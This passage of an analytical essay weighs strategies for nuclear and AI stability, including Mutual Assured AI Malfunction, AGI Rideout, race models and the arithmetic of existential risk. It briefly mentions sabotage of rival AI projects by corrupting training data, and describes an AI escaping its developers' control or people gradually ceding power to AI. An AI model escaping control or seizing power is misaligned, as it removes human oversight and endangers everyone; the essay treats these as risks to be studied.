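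The weaker state can give the leading state a reason to sign an agreement by offering something it wants. For example, China might accept a cap on its missiles in exchange for a cap on American interceptors. China could also strengthen its negotiating position by making its forces harder to find. If that lowered the leading state's estimate of its chance of success from 10% to below 5%, the leading state would do better to sign.

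China has the smaller nuclear arsenal, so equal restraint today would leave it permanently behind. The United States prefers limits on Chinese warheads, and China would presumably prefer limits on American technology. The United States took the same approach in SALT.

### Keeping people in charge of a launch

Governments agree more readily that people should control nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed this principle in 2024. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The Chinese version was vaguer, referring only to keeping AI under human control.

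The principle means little if an officer has five minutes to approve what a machine recommends. The Arms Control Association calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or on any way to hold each other to it. The Association proposes "firebreaks," automatic stops in command systems that would block AI-driven steps toward nuclear use, and forces that do not depend on firing quickly. The second proposal probably matters more, because a government confident that its weapons can survive an attack has time to think and less reason to hand the decision to a machine.

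Some leaders might still want to give up control, because a threat to start a suicidal war is hard to believe in a crisis, and a machine that will fire regardless of how its owner feels at the time makes it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this idea on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Everyone read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, and the researchers varied the threat that Russia made to keep NATO from helping. Explicit nuclear threats worked better than vague ones. All three samples also provided some evidence, though inconsistent, that automated threats were more believable or more effective than those left to human decision.

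A survey about an imaginary war is weak evidence of what a cabinet would do in a real one. Automation also had a drawback for the country making the threat, because the public became more supportive of military spending. The members of Parliament, unlike the public, did not think automation made an accidental launch more likely. If leaders elsewhere share that view, they may underestimate the danger of a system they already have a reason to want.

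### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The second strategy would create a new vulnerability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, because they are in danger whether the rival controls its superintelligence or loses control of it. If every state expects this, none should make the attempt. The paper calls this result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

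Sabotage could begin with spying on developers' messages and phones. Secret interference would follow, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on a data center's power or cooling would come next, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. According to the paper, missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

It also argues that states are already in this position because they cannot protect large data centers. Putting one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still attack it, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

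The comparison with mutual assured destruction is looser than the name suggests.

| | Secure second strike | Threat of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | The victim can wait until after an attack. | The saboteur must act before the project succeeds. |
| **Visibility** | Nuclear explosions on a country's territory are unmistakable. | A dangerous project can look like an ordinary one, and sabotage can look like a bug. |
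| **Threshold** | A large nuclear attack is a clear line. | Nobody has agreed how much progress is too much. |
| **After the threat is carried out** | Both societies lie in ruins, so the threat rarely needs a second use. | The victim repairs the damage, closes the gap in its security and may try again. |

MAIM is closer in timing to a disarming strike than to retaliation. The saboteur has to find and disable the right target in time, so a state that expects to lose its chance has a reason to act early. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe a stage at which AI systems take over AI research and compress ten years of progress into one. If spies need two months to notice this and leaders need two more to respond, the project will by then have made progress that would have taken more than three years at the old pace.

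Sabotage also has to be much more reliable than retaliation to deter a rival. Suppose a decisive lead in AI is worth 100 units, the project costs 10, and sabotage only wastes that money. The project is then worth trying unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 90%. If a nuclear attack would also gain 100 units but retaliation would do 1,000 units of damage, any chance of retaliation above 10% is enough to make the attack not worthwhile.

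The missiles and broader threats at the top of the escalation ladder are a partial answer because they add punishment, but they would target a nuclear-armed state that might retaliate. MAIM has one advantage, which is that a threat to corrupt a training run is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear war because carrying it out is not suicidal.

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a state can hardly deter secret sabotage by threatening to punish it, because it may not know whom to punish. Hendrycks and colleagues see secrecy partly as a benefit, since training runs are unpredictable even without interference and an attack may therefore cause little diplomatic trouble. But that unpredictability could also lead a government to blame a rival for an ordinary failure. Hendrycks and colleagues also want every state's readiness to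 sabotage to be common knowledge, and a government may not learn of a rival's readiness from attacks it mistakes for bugs.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) gives MAIM mixed support. In its simplest model of US-China competition, each side does best by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. This fits the claim that the rivalry leads to sabotage by default. However, both would grow faster if they cooperated. Adding the prospect of a decisive new weapon, or a chance to strike first, makes the competition less stable.

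Hendrycks and colleagues have answers to several of these difficulties:

- **Accidental escalation.** Governments should spell out the steps of escalation in advance and build large data centers far from cities. The new channel between Washington and Beijing could help with the first, once the two sides decide what to report on it.
- **Attacks on harmless projects.** States should use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. AI systems could eventually carry these out and report only whether a site was following the rules, without giving away its secrets.
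- **Fortified data centers.** States should agree not to build them, much as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defenses.

The inspections are the hardest part. The paper itself calls AI inspectors speculative, and both sides would have to trust a machine whose workings neither fully understands. Inspections would also show a rival where the most important computers are, making them easier to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that MAIM requires the computers to stay exposed to attack. They also see the standoff as a temporary way to gain time for better verification.

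### AGI Rideout

In April 2026, Mueller and his RAND colleague David Frelinger proposed nearly the reverse in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026). They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways of countering rivals' military uses of AI. The strategy aims to avoid a disaster during the race, rather than to win the race or slow it. Its name recalls the nuclear planner's phrase for absorbing a first strike before deciding how to respond.

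Mueller's earlier chapter explains how resilience could deter an attack. A state can threaten to punish the attacker, offer rewards for restraint, or make the attack unlikely to succeed. The last option includes hardening and hiding facilities and ensuring that work can continue if some are lost.

Suppose all of a country's AI work depends on one site, and an attack has an 80% chance of destroying it. With ten sites that could each carry on alone, and the same 80% chance of losing each one, the chance of losing all ten is about 11% if the attacks succeed or fail independently. A flaw in software that all the sites use could break that assumption. Training the largest models may also require more chips than any one of the ten would have.

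Cold War stability depended on keeping weapons safe while leaving cities exposed. A state could do both because its missiles and cities were separate. Frelinger and Mueller want AI programs to survive, as the weapons were meant to, while Hendrycks and colleagues want them to stay vulnerable like the cities. But the same data center may serve hospitals and banks and also design weapons. Protecting it makes the economy safer but also shields a project that a rival may fear.

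The danger of Rideout is therefore a security dilemma. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumors of fortified data centers could convince a rival that a bid for dominance has begun. Frelinger and Mueller reasonably reply that two countries can both have resilient AI programs, just as both can have survivable missiles. A state that knows it can recover from an attack also has less reason to attack first.

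That reply works only if a state can survive coming second in AI. If the winner could soon disarm everyone else, the loser would gain little from keeping its own data centers running. Rideout therefore depends on Fearon being right about nuclear weapons, at least until the loser catches up.

Rideout also does little to prevent accidents in the AI race. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the collection by Sarah Kreps and colleagues that competition already leads developers to cut corners on safety. Kreps, a political scientist, answers that a long period of uncertainty about who is ahead could be more dangerous than rapid progress. While they disagree, a strategy that works at any speed of progress is attractive. But if Brundage is right, a well-protected AI program could still cause an accidental catastrophe.

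### Does danger slow an AI race?

Tan argues that fear of such a catastrophe would not slow the race at all. In his model, which he first circulated in 2025, two states compete to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of winning, π the chance that the AGI is safe, D the damage if it is not, and I the cost of deploying it. If the loser gets nothing from a safe AGI, the payoffs are

first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

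second: −(1 − π)D

Both states suffer the same damage, D, if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, so D cancels when a state compares going first with letting its rival go first. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, where V is the value of the prize. With π at 50%, I at 1 and D at 100, a state will race for any prize worth more than 2, although deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 102. Tan calls the range between 2 and 102 the "suicide region." If D rises to 1,000, the top of the range moves to 1,002 but the bottom stays at 2.

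He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a larger D does discourage a first strike. But with these numbers, his formula for the nuclear case also gives 102. The main difference is that waiting preserves the peace in the nuclear model, while in the AI model the rival deploys instead.

Suppose instead that the rival will deploy with probability q if the first state waits. Racing is then worthwhile only when

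V > [I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D] / π

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Prize needed to justify racing |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 50% | 52 |
| 0% | 102 |

If there is even a 10% chance that the rival will hold back, D affects the decision again. Tan cites a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that cooperation can be stable when the expected harm from unsafe AGI outweighs the advantage of going first. He replies that they studied the choice before a race begins, whereas he studies a race already under way. The distinction is fair, but inspections or a credible threat of sabotage could lower q during a race too. Root also finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

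Tan's other important assumption is that the loser cannot retaliate. He expects the winner to dominate every field, including the military one. But a country about to lose everything has little reason to hold back its nuclear weapons, so its threats to use them become easier to believe. If winning carried a 5% chance of a nuclear war in which the winner lost 1,000 units, the prize would have to be worth more than 52 units instead of 2. Deterrence would fail as Tan describes only if AGI disarmed the loser almost at once, and building the necessary sensors and interceptors would probably take years.

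Retaliation cannot deter an accident, however, and Tan's argument about accidents is more troubling. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, and that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 and deployment a loss of 1. The state then expects to lose 50 if its rival goes first but 41 if it goes first itself, even if the prize is worth nothing. A state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's will therefore race harder as the danger grows, and if both states think this way, both will race.

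One of Tan's remedies is for the winner to share the prize. With the numbers above, the winner would have to promise the loser almost half to eliminate the suicide region. A state with overwhelming power could break that promise, unless the loser could still punish it.

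## Should a plan for existential security keep states vulnerable to each other?

If a weaker state can still punish a stronger one, it has some reason to trust the stronger one's promises. Mutual vulnerability gives states this power, but only by keeping a catastrophe possible. That risk may be worth accepting for a government planning for the next five years, but it looks much worse over five centuries.

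In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, or an inescapable dystopia. Existential security is a condition in which this risk "is low and stays low."

Ord wanted existential risk to keep falling. In passages that *What is existential security* quotes, he called zero risk an impossible target and warned that trying to reach it might backfire. At a steady risk of 1% a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% as long as it has already survived. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90%, because 1% + 0.9% + 0.81% and so on never adds up to more than 10%.

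Deterrence does not obviously conflict with this goal, since a threat that everyone believed and nobody could carry out by mistake would do no harm. But a force ready to destroy a society on command can also destroy it because of a false alarm or a misjudged crisis. Governments can reduce that danger with safer procedures and better relations, but probably not enough to meet Ord's standard while the forces exist.

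### What vulnerability prevents

Ord counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so replacing the danger of nuclear war with rule by one unchecked government might not make humanity's future any safer. Jervis argued in 1978 that if one state becomes invulnerable by growing more powerful than the others, its security "provides a base from which it can exploit others." It would lose little if cooperation broke down, so the others would have little leverage over it. They would become afraid and buy more arms. The invulnerability Jervis wanted was mostly passive, meaning it protected a state without helping it threaten anyone.

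Nuclear weapons now provide many of those hostages, because they limit what even a much stronger state can demand. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that if AI removed that limit, the leading state could have an unrivaled ability to dominate the others. The limit would help stop a tyranny with advanced AI from taking over the world, but it also protects bad governments such as Kim Jong Un's.

A state that tries to escape vulnerability can also create the rivalry that makes vulnerability dangerous. Jervis noticed that governments differ in how much security they want. A government that values security above everything else reacts to even minimal threats and demands more arms, which frightens its neighbors. A state that tried to push its own risk of destruction close to zero would behave this way.

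The American debate over the hydrogen bomb is an example. Opponents of a crash program thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a temporary Soviet lead. Supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got the weapon first. The United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952 and the Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb in 1955, which left both countries easier to destroy. American restraint might not have prevented this, because the Soviet Union might have built one anyway.

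Defenses can have a similar effect. *Strategic Defenses* (2019) warns that even a limited defense may stop or reverse arms reductions if it merely appears able to negate a rival's deterrent in some circumstances.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

The case against keeping states vulnerable begins with arithmetic. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe is p and does not change, the chance of at least one in t years is

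1 − (1 − p)^t

A yearly risk of 0.1% comes to about 10% over a century, and a yearly risk of 1% comes to about 63%. To keep the risk over a century to 1%, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.01%.

The yearly risk of nuclear war can be estimated but not measured. In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, divided one path to war into steps. He counted three events in 50 years that could have led to a major crisis, or 6% a year, and assumed that a third of such events would grow into something like the Cuban missile crisis. He then put the chance that such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50%, and the chance that this would lead to all-out war at another 10 to 50%. Multiplying these figures gives a yearly risk between 0.02% and 0.5%, or between 2% and 39% over a century. The highest yearly figure is 25 times the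 lowest because of the wide ranges for the last two steps, which are guesses that can't be checked against history.

The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, for their overall judgment. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Spread evenly over the period, these figures are about 0.24% and 0.05% a year. Both fall within Hellman's range, but a good record on ordinary questions may be weak evidence of accuracy about an event that has never happened.

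### Would a nuclear war be an existential catastrophe?

The immediate deaths would probably not end civilization everywhere, so the risk of global collapse depends largely on nuclear winter. Fires in cities could lift soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world, including in countries that took no part in the war.

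*Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) estimated that famine could kill more than 5 billion people after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after a war between India and Pakistan. The results depend on how much soot the fires produce and how high it rises. *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2018) simulated the fires from a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause lasting cooling. Critics answered that the simulation used an area with much less to burn than a dense city.

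Even the worst of these estimates leaves billions of survivors. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. If the median expert's estimate of 0.24% a year held for that long, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe would be about 22%. Together, these figures imply that only about one nuclear catastrophe in 200 would permanently destroy humanity's potential. This result is very rough because the figures come from different people using different definitions. Still, accumulating risk is a stronger argument against mutual vulnerability when the concern is mass death than when it is humanity's long-term survival, and a war that might kill billions is reason enough to look for an alternative.

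### Why the risk might not stay low

The yearly risk also depends on what governments try to achieve while they are vulnerable. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin (2026) finds a contradiction in the work of Thomas Schelling, who did more than almost anyone to make stability the goal of nuclear policy. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote that the superpowers were partly trapped by their military technology and could reduce the danger by cooperating. But in two other books from the same decade, Schelling explained how a government could exploit the danger of war to get its way.

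Both ideas helped inspire the treaties of 1972 and, through Schelling's friend John McNaughton at the Defense Department, the gradual bombing of North Vietnam. The bombing was meant to send signals rather than defeat an army. Schelling imagined that a similar campaign against China might use small nuclear weapons.

Gavin argues that mutual vulnerability made a major war unwinnable but did not remove the ambitions that a war might have served, such as protecting West Berlin. Paul Nitze, then a senior Defense Department official, later called sending messages with nuclear weapons "a mug's game." He reasoned that if the United States used three, the Soviet Union might use six and the United States twelve, until somebody decided that the real point was to strike first.

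Territorial disputes weaken the case for relying on mutual vulnerability permanently. Two governments content with what they have might keep the yearly risk of nuclear war very low for a long time, but governments that both want Taiwan, or both claim Kashmir, have a reason to keep raising that risk.

Deterrence also does little to prevent dangers that governments do not deliberately cause. A terrorist group may have no territory to retaliate against, and an accident involves no decision that a threat could change. A laboratory that releases an engineered virus may be impossible to identify, and the virus could spread to the country that made it. Ord estimated the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next century, more than 30 times his figure for nuclear war. By his estimates, even perfect nuclear deterrence would leave most existential risk in place.

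### When would an escape pay for itself?

A plan for existential security has to compare two kinds of risk. A state risk accumulates as long as the world stays in some condition, while a transition risk arises once, when the world changes from one condition to another. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites this distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff. Suppose mutual vulnerability carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year, while moving to a safer arrangement carries a one-off risk of 10% and then a yearly risk of 0.05%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for t years is 0.995^t if the world stays as it is and 0.9 × 0.9995^t if it moves. The two chances are equal after about 23 years. Over a century, the chance is 86% if the world moves and 61% if it stays.

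The answer depends heavily on the starting assumptions. The table shows how many years it takes for the lower yearly risk to make up for the risk of the move itself, assuming the move cuts yearly risk by 90% in every case.

| Yearly risk now | One-off risk of 1% | One-off risk of 10% | One-off risk of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 56 years | 585 years | 1,981 years |
| 0.1% | 11 years | 117 years | 396 years |
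| 0.5% | 2 years | 23 years | 79 years |

The top and bottom rows use the two ends of Hellman's range. Depending on which end is right, the same 10% gamble breaks even within a generation or only after nearly six centuries.

The timing of the move can matter as much as its destination. If ten more years of preparation would reduce the one-off risk of moving from 10% to 5%, waiting is slightly better even at a yearly risk of 0.5%. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe through both the wait and the move is then 90.4%, against 89.6% for moving at once. If preparation would reduce the one-off risk only to 8%, waiting is worse.

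The example also treats every catastrophe as final, though most nuclear wars probably would not be, and it ignores the risk of tyranny. If a transition that otherwise succeeds has a 5% chance of producing a permanent dictatorship, and that outcome is as bad as the catastrophe, the break-even point moves from 23 years to about 35.

The calculation also leaves out who would bear the risk. People alive during the transition would face the whole 10% risk, while most of the benefit would go to people born later. Many of those at risk live in countries without nuclear weapons and would have no say in the decision. The government most likely to make the attempt would also expect to gain power if it succeeded, so it has a reason to exaggerate the danger of waiting.

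### If everyone had a shield

Glaser (1984), in *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad*, argued that the superpowers might be less safe with perfect defenses on both sides than with mutual vulnerability. Such defenses do appear to solve Jervis's problem of the invulnerable state, because if both great powers could protect their cities, neither would depend on the other's restraint or be able to use its own safety to exploit the other.

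His best argument was that such a world would not be robust. If neither side can deliver any warheads, the first state able to get ten through the other's shield gains an enormous advantage, whereas a hundred more make little difference when each side can already deliver thousands. Both governments would therefore watch every new missile with alarm and work hard to get past the other's defenses. They would also have less reason to fear a conventional war, since it would no longer seem likely to end in the destruction of their cities.

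A more immediate problem with imperfect shields is that they could favor the side that strikes first. In *Star Wars*, a 1986 debate, the defense analyst John Pike said that if both sides had imperfect defenses, the one that struck first could greatly limit the damage from retaliation. The writer Lionel Abel could see why a better shield on one side would create an inequality, but not why equal shields would.

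The inequality comes from who attacks first. As with Golden Dome, a shield too thin to stop a full attack could still stop the few missiles an enemy has left after a first strike. Even if both sides are equal and have such shields, each has a strong reason to attack first.

Glaser's argument is less persuasive if both sides also have very few offensive weapons, because a shield then only has to stop a small hidden force. But a country may not agree to deep cuts while its rival is building a shield, and may not feel safe making those cuts without a shield of its own.

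### Abolition with the ability to rearm

Jonathan Schell, a writer for The New Yorker, tried to solve this problem of order in his book *The Abolition* (1984). According to The New Republic's *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism*, he proposed that the superpowers freeze their forces, then agree to abolish nuclear weapons, and only then build defenses. A shield that can stop 20 warheads is almost useless against 1,500 but would protect well against a government that had secretly kept 10.

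Schell wanted states to keep the agreement without a world government or an international police force to enforce it. They would comply because they knew that nobody would gain from its collapse. The knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons cannot disappear, so any state that broke the agreement would have to expect its rivals to rearm. A letter to The New York Review of Books described Schell's hope that a country able to rearm within about a month could still deter an attack.

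McFarlane (1984), reviewing *The Abolition*, complained that Schell's plan to abolish nuclear weapons still relied on deterrence. That is true, but no officer could start a nuclear war because of a false alarm if the weapons took a month to build. A harsher review in *The New York Review of Books* pointed out that Schell wanted to freeze the existing political order without explaining whose order it was or who would preserve it.

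Schelling raised the most serious objection in 2009, when abolition had become respectable again. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, he asked what would happen if a major war broke out after disarmament. No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, but one of the countries at war invented, built and used them before the fighting ended. In a future war, countries would already know how to make them. Schelling wrote that enough plutonium for a bomb could be hidden in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator. A responsible government would make sure it had some available and assume that others had done the same.

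He wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," because he expected governments to race to rebuild their nuclear weapons. The first to finish a few could bomb its rivals' laboratories, or threaten to do so unless they admitted its inspectors.

Wohlstetter's test would then apply to laboratories, scientists and hidden plutonium, which would have to survive an attack by whoever finished first. If two countries each need 30 days to rearm and one secretly starts five days early, it will be the only nuclear power in the world for five days. Schelling thought rivals might avoid this by agreeing to rearm together, each building a minimum deterrent under the inspections already in place for disarmament.

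Schell, in a later essay, *The Power of Abolition*, conceded that if Russia broke the abolition agreement, other countries could do nothing to stop it except rearm. He thought smaller violators would be easier to deal with, because great powers that had given up their own nuclear weapons would unite against anyone who wanted to keep them. He also objected to judging abolition only by its dangers, without counting the risks of a world in which more and more countries have the bomb. A.Q. Khan, known as the father of Pakistan's bomb, had secretly sold nuclear technology, and Pakistani scientists had talked with Osama bin Laden.

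Abolition would lower the yearly risk of nuclear war only if it removed more risk from false alarms than it added from crises. Suppose today's risk is 0.5% a year, with 0.2% from false alarms and 0.3% from crises. Abolition would remove the risk from false alarms, so it would raise the total risk only if it increased the chance of a crisis ending in nuclear war by more than two-thirds. Schelling probably thought the increase would be much larger.

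But he was judging abolition by the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon, whereas the size of the war matters more for existential security. A country that had just rebuilt six bombs could kill millions of people, but it could hardly cause the worst kind of nuclear winter. The danger would grow if the war went on and both sides kept building bombs.

Schelling's preference for the existing system also rested on conditions that have changed. In 2009 he saw no sign of an arms race among the nuclear powers and good prospects for further Russian and American cuts, and he did not want to trade away this "nuclear quiet." China has since begun a large buildup, and the last treaty limiting Russian and American long-range forces has expired. These changes make mutual vulnerability a less comfortable alternative to abolition than it was then, but they also make abolition harder to negotiate.

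A less ambitious plan would keep mutual vulnerability but with far fewer weapons. A few hundred warheads that are certain to survive an attack can still deter, and burning fewer cities would produce less soot. But a small force is easier to disarm, so each weapon has to be better protected. Some popular safety measures make weapons harder to protect. Schelling warned that storing warheads away from their missiles gives an attacker three possible targets: the missile, the warhead and the road between them. Such measures reduce the danger of a hasty launch but could increase the temptation to strike first.

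### One power in charge

Dominance by one state or coalition would end the rivalry. Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for complete world domination. A state or coalition with that lead could prevent war between great powers, inspect every laboratory that works on dangerous viruses, and stop reckless AI projects. These abilities would improve existential security, and neither shields nor abolition would provide all of them.

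Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that trying to win such a lead is a bad bet even for the likely winner. Rivals may start a preventive war. The winner's own AI might escape its control, or a few people might take control of the AI and use it to rule. A series of smaller disruptions could make institutions collapse, and people could gradually hand over power to AI systems without deciding to. Making an AI system do what its developers intend addresses only the danger that it escapes their control.

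They also doubt that being first would be enough. A state with very advanced AI might dominate a rival with today's AI, but not one a few months behind. Leads are hard to keep as long as foreign intelligence services can steal the models.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the argument with a payoff table. If neither side races, both get 3. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. People who favor racing might give both sides 2 if both race, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower this to 1 because of the added risks.

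That change does not by itself make restraint the better choice. Racing still gives a state 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Their case depends on showing that one state's restraint can influence the other. Suppose the rival holds back with probability r if the first state does, and with probability s if the first state races. Restraint is worth 3r and racing is worth 1 + 3s, so restraint is better when

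r > s + 1/3

If the rival has only a 10% chance of holding back when the government races, restraint is the better choice once it raises that chance above about 43%. With the original payoff of 2 for mutual racing, the chance would have to rise above 73%. Higher risks therefore make restraint easier to justify, but only for a government that expects its example, threats or offers to change its rival's behavior considerably.

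Even a state that achieved dominance might not feel safe. Jervis quoted the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that he found a new sphere to guard at every discussion of Indian defense. The gateways of India, he said, "are getting further and further away from India." A world power that wanted to eliminate every threat could find new ones in private laboratories, foreign universities and its own opposition parties.

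A coalition would be better than a single state if its members could check one another, for example if each controlled part of the computing power and could refuse to let the others use it. But a US-led coalition that excluded China would look to Beijing much like American dominance. A coalition would have to include the main rivals to reduce their fear, which would make it closer to an arms control agreement.

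### If AI ends mutual vulnerability anyway

Advanced AI might eventually let one state escape retaliation, whether or not anyone thinks this is wise. If it does, how the change happens will still matter a great deal.

The most dangerous time would probably be before the leader's new weapons worked, when a rival could see that it was about to lose its deterrent but could still use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war especially plausible when the leader will not or cannot make a credible promise not to dominate others. Such a promise is most credible while the rival can still punish the leader for breaking it, so the leader has to make commitments before it deploys its interceptors and sensors. Making them takes time that an AI race may not allow, because AI can speed up research much more than negotiations, legislation or the growth of trust.

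**Shared access** to AI and its benefits could make losing the race less frightening. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that Russia might avoid falling hopelessly behind if another country, such as China, gave it computing power and advanced models. The United States could offer rivals something similar, but models that help a rival hide its launchers might also help it find American ones or design a virus. Sharing medicines, cheap energy and the income from AI would be safer, but it wouldn't protect the rival's submarines.

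Rivals may also doubt that the offer is real. When Reagan promised at Reykjavik in 1986 to share missile defense technology, Gorbachev answered that the United States would not even share its dairy equipment. Theft already gives rivals some access to the leader's models, which narrows its advantage. But a government cannot control who gets stolen models, and they might reach terrorists.

**Assurances** could work by reducing what the losing side has to fear. Jervis described a plan to guarantee a fair price for the property of white Rhodesians who left the country. He expected the plan to persuade more of them to stay, because people who could safely leave later had no need to rush out before everyone else. A state falling behind in AI might likewise wait if it knew that losing would not be a disaster.

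Suppose the weaker state would lose 500 units if the leader dominated it. Sabotage would prevent domination but carry a 10% risk of a war in which the weaker state would lose 1,000 units, so the expected loss from sabotage is 100. The weaker state would then prefer sabotage if it thought the chance of domination was above 20%. If a guarantee of its territory and form of government reduced the loss from domination to 200, it would prefer sabotage only if it thought the chance was above 50%. The guarantee can therefore help even if the weaker state does not fully trust it.

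White Rhodesians could look to outside governments to pay them, but no stronger power would exist to enforce the promises of a state with a decisive lead in AI. Even a sincere leader cannot bind later governments, a problem Jervis saw in every international agreement, because new leaders come to power and values change.

Physical arrangements would be harder to reverse than promises. The leader could build some of its most important data centers in other countries, which could then shut them down. It could also keep fewer interceptors than the number of warheads its rival is sure to have left after an attack. It would then still lose several cities if it tried to conquer the rival, a smaller catastrophe than the one that threatens it today. Once the leader was safe from retaliation, it would have little reason to accept such limits, so its rivals would need to get the agreement while they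 could still retaliate.
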